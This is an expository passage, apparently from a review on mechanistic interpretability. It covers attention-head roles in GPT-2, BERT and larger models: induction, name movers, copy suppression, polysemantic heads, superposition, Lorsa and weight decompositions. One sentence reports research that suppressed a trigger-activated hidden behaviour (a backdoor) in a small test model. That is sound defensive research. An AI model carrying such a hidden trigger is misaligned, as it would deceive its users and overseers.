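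The comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their causal effect on tasks taught by example, but selected induction heads for their attention to random tokens, so we would expect the first group to matter more on such tasks. They tested the heads on different tasks from those used for scoring, which rules out heads that matter only for the scoring tasks but doesn't remove the advantage. Models can apparently do without heads that are only induction heads, which is the more informative result.

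This revises the common interpretation of Olsson and colleagues more than their measurements. On the gap between early and late tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, neither group mattered more than random heads, which is awkward for the view that the causal evidence is best there. (Olsson and colleagues trained their own small models, so the results don't conflict directly.)

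A head's role can also change during training. Some heads with high induction scores early in training later became function-vector heads, but no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps a model learn the more complex mechanism that replaces it.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain a whole behavior rather than a single head. They chose the indirect-object task mentioned earlier, in which GPT-2 small should complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One way to solve the task is to list the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other.

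The model gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John" in 99.3% of such prompts. The average difference is 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. This measure compares only the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a test case, reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the model, presumably because it counts an answer as correct only if the name is the model's top prediction.

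The team worked backwards from the answer using path patching. They ran the model on a prompt and on a version with three unrelated names. They replaced one head's output with its output from the second run, but only along its direct path to the logits, keeping all other heads as they were. If the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" shrank, the head had directly supported "Mary". After testing every head this way, they looked for earlier heads that influenced the ones they had found, and continued back to the first layer.

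The resulting circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%, grouped into seven classes. The team also gives a share of 1.1%, which counts each head separately at every token position. Researchers number the layers and heads of GPT-style models from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head of the tenth layer.

| Class | Heads | Attends from → to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" → first "John" | Marks "went" as the word after "John" |
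| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" → first "John" | Signals a repeated name and its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" → "went" | Sends the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" → second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" → "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
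| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" → "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Final "to" → various names | Replaces the name movers if they are off |

At the second "John", the early heads detect that the name has occurred before. At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") read this signal and pass it to the name movers' queries. The name movers would otherwise attend to any earlier name, but the signal makes them attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it.

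To test whether the name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of single names through the heads' matrices, a method that doesn't depend on the attention map. In more than 95% of cases, the name was among the five tokens with the highest logits, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The S-inhibition heads mainly transmit a position, so "ignore the name in that place" describes their signal better than "ignore John". The team replaced the outputs of all four heads with outputs from altered prompts. When the altered prompts had other names in the same places, the difference between "Mary" and "John" fell only from 3.55 to 2.45. When they kept the repeated name but reversed the position signal, the difference became −0.99, so the model preferred "John". Reversing both the name and the position made it −3.16.

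The circuit also led to a correct prediction. If the model identifies the answer as the name that isn't repeated, repeating "Mary" should confuse it. When the team inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred "John" in 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the model preferred "John" in 0.4%. The team concedes that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

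All the prompts came from 15 similar templates, so the names of the classes could be too narrow. To check, the team ran the model on random tokens. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads, and heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to earlier copies of the current token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 behaved like ordinary induction heads, which help predict that "went" will follow "John" again, but in the circuit they help mark a repeated name. Later components can therefore use a head's output for a different purpose even when its attention pattern stays the same.

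### Backup heads and the missing parts of the circuit

When Wang and colleagues switched off all three name movers, the difference between the two names fell by only 5%, because other heads took over without any retraining. The team labeled eight of these heads backup name movers, using an arbitrary cutoff for the size of their effect. The eight heads behave quite differently from one another. Four resemble the name movers even in normal operation, two copy both names equally, and the other two attend mainly to "John".

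The team suspect that the model learned this redundancy because of dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training to make it robust. The redundancy makes ablations misleading, since a researcher who removed only the name movers would wrongly conclude that they hardly matter.

Backup heads also make it hard to tell whether a circuit is complete. When Wang and colleagues kept the 26 heads and replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages, the circuit retained 87% of the difference between the names. But a simpler 13-head version, which leaves out the backup and negative heads, did about as well, so this test can't establish that the larger circuit is right.

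A stricter test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checks whether this harms both equally. It did when the team removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when the team searched for sets that would expose a difference, they found some for which the two results differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original difference between the names. The full model must therefore use components that the circuit lacks. It isn't clear what is missing, because the sets mixed heads from several classes.

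The explanation also leaves out most of what the feed-forward networks do. The team left them intact in the main experiments. Removing just one usually did little harm, but removing all except the first made the model prefer the wrong name.

### Copy suppression in ordinary text

Head 10.7 looked odd in the indirect-object circuit because it worked against the right answer. Wang and colleagues guessed that it might help the model hedge. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues examined the same head on OpenWebText, a reconstruction of the web text that GPT-2 learned from, and found a more general role.

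McDougall and colleagues give the example "All's fair in love and war". After "and", earlier components predict "love" again, since a word that has occurred once often recurs. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". They call this copy suppression. It requires that the model is already predicting a token, that the token occurs earlier in the text, and that the head attends to it and suppresses it.

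The head behaves the same way on the indirect-object task. The name movers predict "Mary", which occurs earlier, so the head suppresses it, although here "Mary" is the correct answer. This behavior also explains why, on repeated random sequences, the head lowers the logit of the correct token more than any other head does. A researcher who had seen only one of these artificial tasks would have defined the head's role too narrowly.

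McDougall and colleagues looked at the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, which account for half of its benefit to the model. In a sample of these, 80% met their criteria for copy suppression. They also studied the head's matrices across the whole vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, attending to the token would make it one of the ten that the head suppresses most. For 95.7%, a prediction of the token matched the token itself better than any other.

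Their main test removes everything the head does except copy suppression. At each position, they keep the head's reading only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicts most strongly at that point. From each of these readings, they keep only the part that lowers the logit of the token in question. They then measure how far the model's predictions move, using KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is

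$$1 - \frac{\bar D_{\text{kept}}}{\bar D_{\text{removed}}}$$

The numerator is the average shift when only copy suppression remains, and the denominator is the average shift when the head's entire direct effect is gone. If those were 0.023 and 0.100, the ratio would be 0.23, and copy suppression would explain the remaining 77%. The measured figure was 76.9% overall and 88.1% for the 1% of predictions where the head matters most.

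The average includes text on which the description fails, but the test is lenient in that it uses the head's real attention weights. The description therefore doesn't have to predict when the head becomes active or how strongly, which the team acknowledge they can't explain precisely. The result also concerns one unusual head in one small model. The team found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models and signs of it in GPT-2 medium, but did not work out the mechanism there.

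Copy suppression explains part of the model's resistance to ablation. Once the name movers are ablated, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so head 10.7 has less to suppress. The numbers below are invented and show each group's contribution to the difference between "Mary" and "John".

| Heads | Normal | Name movers off | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3.0 | 0 | |
| Negative name movers | −1.5 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
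| Backup name movers | 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.9 |

The total falls by only 5%, and the negative heads provide 1.2 of the 2.9 points of compensation, or 41%. In GPT-2 small, McDougall and colleagues measured 39%. Backup heads instead attend less to a name when the name movers copy it, so they become more active when the name movers are off. The team could explain only part of how this happens.

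### Four kinds of evidence for a role

Quirke tested whether claims about head roles hold in three larger chat models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The prompts covered arithmetic, number comparison, digit properties, dates and clock times, with factual questions as a control. Quirke looked for four kinds of evidence in each of the 18 combinations of model and prompt type.

*Necessity* means that removing a head damages the task. Quirke zeroed each head in turn, measured the drop in the log-probability of the right answer, and subtracted the largest drop on any other kind of prompt:

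$$s_h = \Delta_{\text{target}}(h) - \max_{f \neq \text{target}} \Delta_f(h)$$

The five heads chosen with this score were cleanly selective as a set in 13 of the 18 combinations. In two others, intervening on the heads also caused substantial damage elsewhere, and in the remaining three the heads weren't selective.

Two of the 13 are for factual questions, which leaves 11 of the 15 combinations that involve a computation. The line between clean and broad sets is also unclear. The Llama set for dates counts as clean although it damages another kind of prompt 60% as much as it damages date prompts, while a Mistral set for digits counts as broad at 44%. Each kind of prompt had only 25 examples, and at least one clean result weakened on a larger set. On 120 arithmetic prompts, removing Qwen's leading arithmetic head spoiled 9.2% of the answers, but it also spoiled up to 10.0% of the answers to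 another kind of prompt.

*Decodability* means that a probe can read information about the task from a head's output. Probes on the selected sets of heads identified the kind of prompt with 76% to 93% accuracy, but probes on randomly chosen heads from the same layers did as well or better, so high accuracy doesn't distinguish the selected heads.

*Same-prompt repair* means that restoring a head's normal output undoes the damage from removing it. To see when the head is needed, Quirke restored its output either while the model read the prompt or while it produced the answer.

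*Cross-prompt transfer* is the most demanding test. If a head carries the instruction to add, moving its output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt should make the model more likely to give the sum. This effect must also be larger than in control transfers, such as those between two prompts for the same operation.

Qwen's heads for clock times, mentioned earlier, show how the four can diverge. Removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, which cut its probability to about 15% of the original. The largest drop on other prompts was 0.486. The leading head, 0.0, is needed while the model reads the prompt. Restoring it at that stage repaired most of the damage, but restoring it during the answer repaired only 0.06.

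Moving this head's output between prompts had a broad effect, which weakens the earlier evidence that the head carries the request to add or subtract hours. If it did carry that request, moving its output from a prompt asking for the time three hours after five o'clock to one asking for the time three hours before should make "eight" more likely. The log-probability of the source prompt's answer did rise, but it rose more in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation. Unrelated wrong answers also became more likely. Such a broad effect makes sense for a head in the first layer, which can read only the individual tokens.

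Other heads repaired nearly all the damage but had almost no effect when moved:

| Model and task | Head | Share of damage repaired | Change in the source answer's log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 0.0 | 0.82 | +1.209 (control +1.338) |
| Llama, digits | 0.5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | 8.11 | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparison | 6.4 | 1.04 | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |

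Quirke's use of zeroing may explain some of these cases. If a head writes nearly the same vector for every date prompt, later components may depend on that constant. Zeroing the head would then do damage that restoring it repairs, but moving its output between two date prompts would change little. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average partly to avoid this problem. Using the same method here would help distinguish heads that carry information about the request from heads that supply a constant.

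None of the heads and sets in Quirke's main comparison passed the transfer test. But the full set of controls covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and computation, and the method might not detect a portable instruction even if there were one. Quirke tried it on a function vector, which is known to carry a task between prompts. The vector raised the success rate on comparisons from 0.267 to 0.800 in prompts that left the task open, but had no effect in prompts that explicitly asked for the opposite. The failed head transfers also used prompts that asked for the opposite.

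A second check used small transformers trained from scratch to add and subtract. In one of three training runs, the model formed a compact internal state for the operation, and moving that state changed the answer in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. The other two runs formed no such state, so they provided no test of the method. The successful run tested a direction in the residual stream, not the output of a head. Quirke acknowledges that neither check shows the method would work on heads in the large models.

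Transfer between conflicting prompts can succeed, though. When Wang and colleagues transferred the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads from prompts with the names' roles reversed, GPT-2 small switched its answer from "Mary" to "John". They had traced that signal through the model and transferred the output of every head they knew to carry it. Quirke transferred the outputs of single heads, or of sets of five chosen by how much damage removing them causes, and such a set may include only some of the heads that convey the request.

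## Heads that do several jobs and jobs spread over several heads

If several heads share one function, as may have happened in Quirke's transfer tests, each can look unimportant or meaningless on its own. A single head can also do several unrelated things, so any one label leaves out much of what it does. In both cases, the individual head is the wrong unit to assign a role to.

### One head with at least three jobs

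*A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* traces how a small model without feed-forward networks predicts argument names in the documentation of Python functions. One head, 1.4, did different things in different parts of the same prompt. Researchers later examined this head on 5,000 prompts from the model's training data, producing about 5 million rows of attention maps.

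The researchers assigned a row to a behavior if that behavior accounted for at least 95% of the pattern. Most often, the head attended to a few preceding tokens. The next most common rows were those where it attended to the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, and those that fit no category. The current token didn't determine the behavior. At two common tokens for an indented new line, about 87% of rows fit no category, and the researchers believe that most of these show another pattern, in which the head attends to an earlier line with deeper indentation.

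They then wrote prompts for three of the behaviors. At the position where the head should matter, they redirected all its attention to the start of the text.

| Behavior | The head attends to | Correct top prediction, normal → redirected | Probability of correct token, normal → redirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | The token after an earlier copy of the current one | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
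| Indentation | An earlier line with deeper indentation | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Previous token | The tokens just before the current one | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

Redirecting the head at other positions had little effect, so the damage comes from losing the behavior in question. The model clearly uses all three behaviors, but the prompts followed narrow templates (the induction prompts used only three pairs of tokens), so the figures don't measure how much each behavior matters in ordinary text.

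### A census of GPT-2 small

To find out how common such heads are, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs*, went through all 144 heads of GPT-2 small using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a vector *z* as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$\hat z = b + \sum_k f_k d_k$$

Here *b* is a constant vector, each $d_k$ is a direction called a feature, and $f_k$ is the feature's strength on this input. Training minimizes the difference between *z* and $\hat z$ while keeping most strengths at zero. Researchers hope that each feature then stands for one recognizable thing, such as "the text is about cars".

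In GPT-2 small, *z* is the value mixtures of a layer's 12 heads, joined end to end. Each feature therefore has 12 blocks of 64 numbers, one per head, and a block's norm indicates how strongly that head writes the feature. For each head, the team collected the ten features whose blocks had the largest norms. One team member then looked at the texts where these features were active and judged whether the ten belonged together.

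| Judgment on a head's top ten features | Heads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All related | 14 | 9.7% |
| All related except one or two | 8 | 5.6% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| None of the above | 118 | 81.9% |

The team concluded that over 90% of the heads do at least two jobs. The 14 heads that may have only one job include head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, and head 8.1, which copies prepositions.

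This is the closest thing to a full survey of a model's heads, but its result depends heavily on how strictly one judges. If a head can have one or two odd features and still count as having a single role, the count rises from 14 to 22. All ten features of head 5.10 track the topic of a text and make related words more likely. The team counted the head as polysemantic because some of the topics are unrelated, but acknowledged that one could call it a general "context" head. They also spent little time on each head and describe the labels as a rough heuristic. An annotator may miss roles outside the top ten features, or mistake examples of one broad function for several functions.

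The labels reflect something real about the heads. The annotator mostly didn't know which heads other researchers had studied, yet identified several of them correctly. But some heads from the indirect-object circuit showed no sign of their roles there, perhaps because those roles are only a small part of what the heads do.

The team also tested a few labels without using the autoencoders. The features of head 10.2 suggested that it both copies numbers and completes web addresses. The team zeroed each head in that layer in turn, and zeroing 10.2 hurt performance by far the most on both kinds of prompt. The results for other heads were less clear, often because the first guess at a head's role was too broad.

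Features can also distinguish two heads that share a label. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 both do induction, but judging by its features, 5.1 appeared to need several matching tokens in a row. When the team altered natural text so that only one token matched, 5.1's average induction score fell from about 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5's stayed around 0.45.

### One job or several?

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes two heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial chat model from Anthropic, that show how hard it can be to count a head's jobs. Earlier work had found that one of them helps measure the width of a line by attending from each line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, the same head also links the pieces of split words, such as "ability" to "interpret", and the two halves of years, such as "776" to "1". The queries, keys and outputs for the three behaviors form separate clusters,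 so this head is probably polysemantic. When the researchers tested a range of years, they found that the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit they had not seen in its attention maps or in their analysis of its features.

The other head was known for picking the right option in multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples on ordinary text were multiple-choice questions. The features involved also differed completely between tasks such as classifying sentiment and following a dialogue. Yet the head's key matrix maps several of these features close together, although they are almost at right angles in the residual stream, and the head copies what it finds in every case. An annotator who grouped the features by topic could easily miss this and call the head polysemantic. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that it has one general job, retrieving content that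 the model has marked as relevant. They aren't fully convinced, partly because they have no description precise enough to test on new examples.

The number of jobs a head has therefore depends on how general a description one accepts. Pande and colleagues assigned up to eight roles to BERT heads, but those heads may follow a single positional pattern. The choice of description matters less for the line-width head, because no natural description covers years, split words and line breaks without also covering much that the head does not respond to.

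### Five functions in two heads

Attention superposition is the hypothesis that a model performs more attention functions than it has heads, by spreading functions over several heads and using the same head for several functions. Finding a polysemantic head, one that performs unrelated functions, isn't enough to prove it, because superposition also requires functions that involve several heads. Luger and colleagues point out that a head's output has many dimensions, so one head can write unrelated results in different directions, and later components can separate them without using any other head's output.

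Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) shows in a toy model that five functions can share two heads. Each function *f* has an attention pattern $A_f$, which changes from input to input, and a fixed matrix $W_f$ that determines what it reads and writes. The correct output is the sum of the five results, with negative numbers set to zero. The model gets the five patterns and has to imitate this with two heads. It learns two numbers per function, $m_{1f}$ and $m_{2f}$, which determine how much of the function goes into each head:

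$$\hat A_h = \sum_f m_{hf} A_f \qquad \hat W_h = \sum_g m_{hg} W_g$$

If *X* contains the token vectors, the two heads together produce

$$\sum_h \hat A_h X \hat W_h = \sum_{f,g} (m_f \cdot m_g)\, A_f X W_g$$

before negative numbers become zero. The terms with *f* = *g* are the five functions. The others are interference, in which the attention pattern of one function moves the information that belongs to another. Interference between two functions disappears if their pairs of numbers are at right angles, but in two dimensions only two directions can be at right angles to each other. Five functions can't avoid it.

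The trained model arranged the functions much as networks had arranged features in Anthropic's earlier work on superposition, where five features in two dimensions form a regular pentagon. An exact pentagon would give these numbers:

| Function | Share in head 1 | Share in head 2 | Strength when only function 1 should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.59 | −0.81 |
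| 4 | −0.81 | −0.59 | −0.81 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.95 | 0.31 |

The output contains function 1 at full strength, plus unwanted parts of the other four. This interference does little harm because each $W_f$ is mostly zeros, so it affects few entries of the output, and setting negative numbers to zero removes some of it. When the matrices had few zeros, the researchers mostly saw no sign of superposition. Anyone who looked at head 1 alone would see a blend of all five patterns.

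Sharing is easier in the toy model than in a real transformer because the toy model is given the attention patterns and can mix them with negative shares. A real head has to compute its pattern and can't have negative attention weights.

Researchers have also found heads that divide up a computation in a toy model with ordinary attention. The model reads a sequence with exactly two tokens from 1 to 4 and has to give the answer assigned to that pair. One head attends to a 2 if there is one, and otherwise to a 3, then a 4, then a 1. The other head uses the reverse order: 1, 4, 3, 2. If the sequence contains 3 and 4, the first head attends to the 3. Because it would have attended to a 2 if there were one, the other token must be 1, 3 or 4, and the head raises the answers for those three pairs. The second head attends to the 4 and raises the answers for 4 with 2, 3 or 4. The answer for 3 and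 4 is the only one that both heads raise.

Neither head's map shows the answer, but a single head could solve the task if its vectors had at least four dimensions.

### Indirect evidence from language models

*Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports several attempts to find attention superposition in real models. The team first tried to train a replacement for an attention layer, with many more heads and a penalty for complicated ones. Some of the new heads were interpretable, including a few that seemed to do induction, but the results were "always somewhat messy". Training many heads efficiently was difficult, and the team had to choose many settings without a clear measure of which were best. They suspected that the training was at fault and that the approach could probably work, though not easily.

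They then trained multi-token transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. These transcoders learn features, much like a sparse autoencoder, but keep the layer's original attention patterns and give each feature its own weighted combination of them. Many of the features had clear attention patterns. One, for example, attended to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Induction features relied mainly on heads already known to do induction.

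To test for superposition, the team restricted each feature to a single head. Transcoders with this restriction usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and their features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. The team took this as moderate evidence for superposition.

The restriction would also be a problem if several heads did similar jobs. If two heads performed induction in slightly different cases, a feature tied to one head would miss the cases the other handled. Such overlap could also explain part of another result, that one autoencoder for layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate ones. The team had chosen those layers because they contained the clearest induction heads, so a shared dictionary could need fewer entries just because it described induction once.

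*Progress on Attention* concludes with more confidence that superposition exists across both heads and layers. A year later, Luger and colleagues, also at Anthropic, still suspect that some functions are spread over several heads but write that they have "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They want to see a behavior that is hard to interpret in any one head but clear when you look at several together. These positions are compatible, because better reconstruction can suggest that heads share functions without identifying a shared function.

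### Thousands of one-dimensional heads

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained a replacement layer that gets around some of these difficulties by severely limiting what each new head can do. They call the method Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa. To avoid confusion with the original heads, this section calls the new ones units. Each unit reads one number from each token and writes in one direction:

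$$z_i^u = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}^u \,(w_v^u \cdot x_j) \qquad \hat y_i = \sum_{u \in \text{top } K} z_i^u\, w_o^u$$

Unit *u* multiplies the number it reads from each token *j* by an attention weight, adds the results to get its activity $z_i^u$, and writes along its own fixed direction $w_o^u$. Only the *K* most active units at each position contribute to the summed output $\hat y_i$. Training minimizes the difference between $\hat y_i$ and the original layer's output.

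In Pythia-160M, 6,144 units replace the 12 heads of each layer, with 64 active at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, 32,768 units replace the 32 heads of each layer, with 128 active at a time. The replacement has eight times as many parameters as the original layer. The units share attention patterns in groups of 64 or 128, so they are not fully independent. A Pythia layer has 96 learned patterns, and most of the variety comes from what the units read and write.

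Lorsa recovered units for several known roles, including induction, name moving, copy suppression and attention sinks. It also recovered a successor unit, which attends to a number and predicts the next one. Many units are narrower than the heads they resemble. One does induction only for the word "you" and another only for last names. He et al. also presented a version at ICLR 2026 that describes character-level induction.

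The units for arithmetic in Llama show how several crude signals can add up to a precise one. For "36 + 62 =", three units respond to the first number:

- one is active for numbers from 27 to 43
- one for numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6
- one for numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8

Only 36 fits all three. Another three units identify 62 in the same way.

For each Pythia unit, the team calculated how many original heads it takes to account for 90% of the unit's output. The share of units spread over several heads is about 25% in the main text but about half in the more detailed appendix, where a quarter of the units draw on two heads, an eighth on three and an eighth on more than three. The share also depends on the 90% threshold, since a unit that gets 89% of its output from one head and 11% from another counts as spread over two.

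A unit may also be spread over several heads because those heads do the same job. The unit for "you" draws almost equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7, which are both induction heads. Someone who studied either head alone would have found the function, so this isn't the kind of example Luger and colleagues are looking for.

The GPT-2 census found that most heads do several things, many of which the annotator could label. He and colleagues cite it as further evidence, but they misread it as a failed attempt to interpret over 90% of the heads.

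### How much the units depend on the method

Lorsa's units approximate the layer's output, and in one comparison they left 11.3% of its variation unexplained. Keeping the original heads' query and key matrices raised that figure only to 12.4%, so learning new attention patterns improved accuracy very little. The errors also resemble those of sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer. This suggests that both methods miss some of the same structure, and a function that neither can represent would never show up as a unit.

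Lorsa's units also need labels, so He and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o describe each unit from its most active examples, then use that description to predict the unit's activity on other text. In 24 comparisons with sparse autoencoder features, Lorsa's units scored higher in six and lower in three, with no significant difference in the rest. This procedure is more systematic than one person's judgment, but half of the test examples came from texts on which the unit was most active. Such examples can mislead, as they did with the BERT neurons whose top sentences were unrelated.

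The division into units isn't obviously unique. Researchers choose how many units to train and how many may be active, and the design forces each unit to write in one direction. Luger and colleagues object that this splits jobs such as copying, which needs many directions, into pieces that might make more sense as one unit. Separate induction units for "you", last names and abbreviations seem to be an example. Finding thousands of units therefore doesn't show that the original layer has thousands of functions.

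Most of Lorsa's units are also never active. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) attributes part of the problem to the units' random starting values, since real attention outputs occupy only some of the available directions. Starting the units within those directions left far fewer unused and improved the reconstruction. In addition, He and colleagues failed to find units that work together across layers, as a previous-token head and an induction head do. This cooperation is among the best-understood facts about attention, so a complete account would have to include it.

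### Splitting the model's own weights

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, avoid training a new layer by splitting each head's matrices mathematically. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

Singular value decomposition splits the matrix a head uses to move information into simple pieces. Each piece reads along one direction ($u_k$), multiplies the result by a number ($\sigma_k$) and writes along another direction ($v_k$). The reading directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the writing directions. The pieces add up to exactly the original matrix, and they are essentially unique as long as no two have the same $\sigma_k$.

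The team gave each component of GPT-2 small, including those in the feed-forward networks, a gate with a value between 0 and 1. They then fitted the gates to close as many as possible while preserving the model's predictions on one task.

| Task | Pieces removed | Accuracy, full → reduced | Exact match with full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91.3% | 0.79 → 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Pronoun gender | 96.8% | 0.77 → 0.75 | 0.86 |
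| Greater than (giving a later year) | 95.2% | not applicable | 0.33 |

Ahmad and colleagues report minimal impact on the pronoun and year tasks. That is a fair description of the pronoun results, but on the year task the reduced model matches the original only a third of the time.

They then looked at head 9.6, one of the name movers in the indirect-object circuit. Names average 3.52 along one direction, while action words such as "went" average −4.44. A second direction also picks out names and tends to respond more to the first mention, and a third responds almost only to the first token of the text. They conclude that the head carries out several independent computations.

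Those three directions could equally be parts of one job. A head that copies names has to distinguish names from other words, and it has to attend to something when there is no name to copy. Head 1.4 in the four-layer model, by contrast, handles both indentation and repeated words. A model's functions also may not line up with directions at right angles, and functions in superposition would not. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for treating the directions as meaningful.

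*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, from the research company Goodfire, also splits matrices into pieces that each read and write one direction. But it allows more pieces than a matrix has dimensions, and training chooses them by their effect on the model's predictions. For every token, a second network estimates which pieces the model needs. The researchers then remove the unneeded pieces in many combinations, including ones chosen by a search to do as much damage as possible. A simpler test would wrongly classify two pieces that cancel each other out as unneeded, because removing both changes nothing.

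The researchers applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and six heads per layer. It produced about 10,000 active pieces, and the model needs an average of 205 of them at each token. Because a piece can span several heads, they think this may be the first satisfying decomposition of attention computations that involve more than one head.

The pieces add up almost exactly to the original weights. With all of them, the model's loss is 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. Keeping only the needed pieces raises the loss to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on how strictly the researchers define "needed". The original model reached a loss of 3.02 after 8% of its training, so the selected pieces leave out a good deal of what it learned later.

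A further weakness is that pieces that seem unneeded can do serious damage in the wrong combination. After 20 steps of the search for damaging combinations, the predictions differ from the original by a KL divergence of 0.83. After 160 steps, they differ by 25.3, compared with 67.2 when every matrix is zero. The researchers argue that complete resistance to such a search isn't necessarily desirable, but they also noticed that some pieces took part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the input was strongly positive or negative along the direction they read. Even units much smaller than heads can thus be polysemantic.

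Researchers can also judge the pieces by whether changing them has predictable effects. The Goodfire team edited their model by hand to change how it predicts emoticons. In *Feature-Resolved Attention*, Manning-Coe, Aljaafari and colleagues split attention into contributions from individual features. They used these contributions to completely suppress a hidden behavior that a trigger sets off in a small test model. Such results show that researchers can use a decomposition to control the behavior, though a different way of dividing the same weights might work equally well.

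## Whether the same heads appear when a model is retrained

Almost every claim so far about what a particular head does is based on a single trained copy of a model, such as Google's BERT-base or OpenAI's GPT-2 small. If either model had been trained with a different random seed, its heads might have learned to do different things.

Before training, the heads of a layer are interchangeable, since each is a set of random matrices. If one head happens to attend slightly more than the others to the previous token, training will probably strengthen that tendency. The model's design doesn't determine which head this will be, or whether one head or three will end up attending to the previous token.

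Researchers who study a released model are therefore studying a selected one, even if they had no say in the selection. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that organizations release models for commercial or research reasons, so the available models are not a representative sample of possible ones. Testing a head on more sentences doesn't correct for this, because every test uses the same trained model.

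### Matching heads across 1,210 models

Bali and colleagues likened the study of isolated heads to cherry-picking. To find out how representative such heads are, they trained 1,210 GPT-style models in 26 configurations. Twenty-four of these combine 2, 4 or 8 layers with 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without feed-forward networks, and with one of two training algorithms. The other two are GPT-2 small with each algorithm. The team trained 50 copies of each smaller configuration and five of each GPT-2 small configuration, and copies of the same configuration differ only in their random seed.

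Head numbers are arbitrary, so the team had to find each head's counterpart by its behavior. They picked one copy as the anchor and calculated a stability score for each of its heads:

1. They ran a prompt through the anchor and a second copy, and computed the cosine similarity between the attention maps of two heads. It is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps with no overlap.
2. They averaged this similarity over 100 prompts.
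3. They did the same for every head in the same layer of the second copy and kept the highest average.
4. They averaged these best matches over all the other copies.

In symbols, the stability of head *h* in anchor *m* is

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\ \max_{j}\ \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \cos\bigl(A_h^m(p),\, A_j^n(p)\bigr)$$

where *N* is the number of copies, *P* the set of prompts and *A* an attention map.

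If two heads each put all their attention on one token at a time, their cosine similarity is the share of positions at which they attend to the same token. For example, in "She fed the cat", a previous-token head and a head that always attends to the first token both attend to "She" from "fed". They also both attend to "She" from "She" itself, because a GPT-style head cannot attend to later tokens. They differ at "the" and "cat", so their similarity is 0.5.

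Here are invented averages over all prompts for one anchor head, in an example where each layer has only two heads.

| Compared with | First head | Second head | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 2 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Copy 3 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Copy 4 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The head's stability is 0.80, the average of the last column. The head has a close counterpart in copy 2 and probably none in copy 3, but the average doesn't show this difference.

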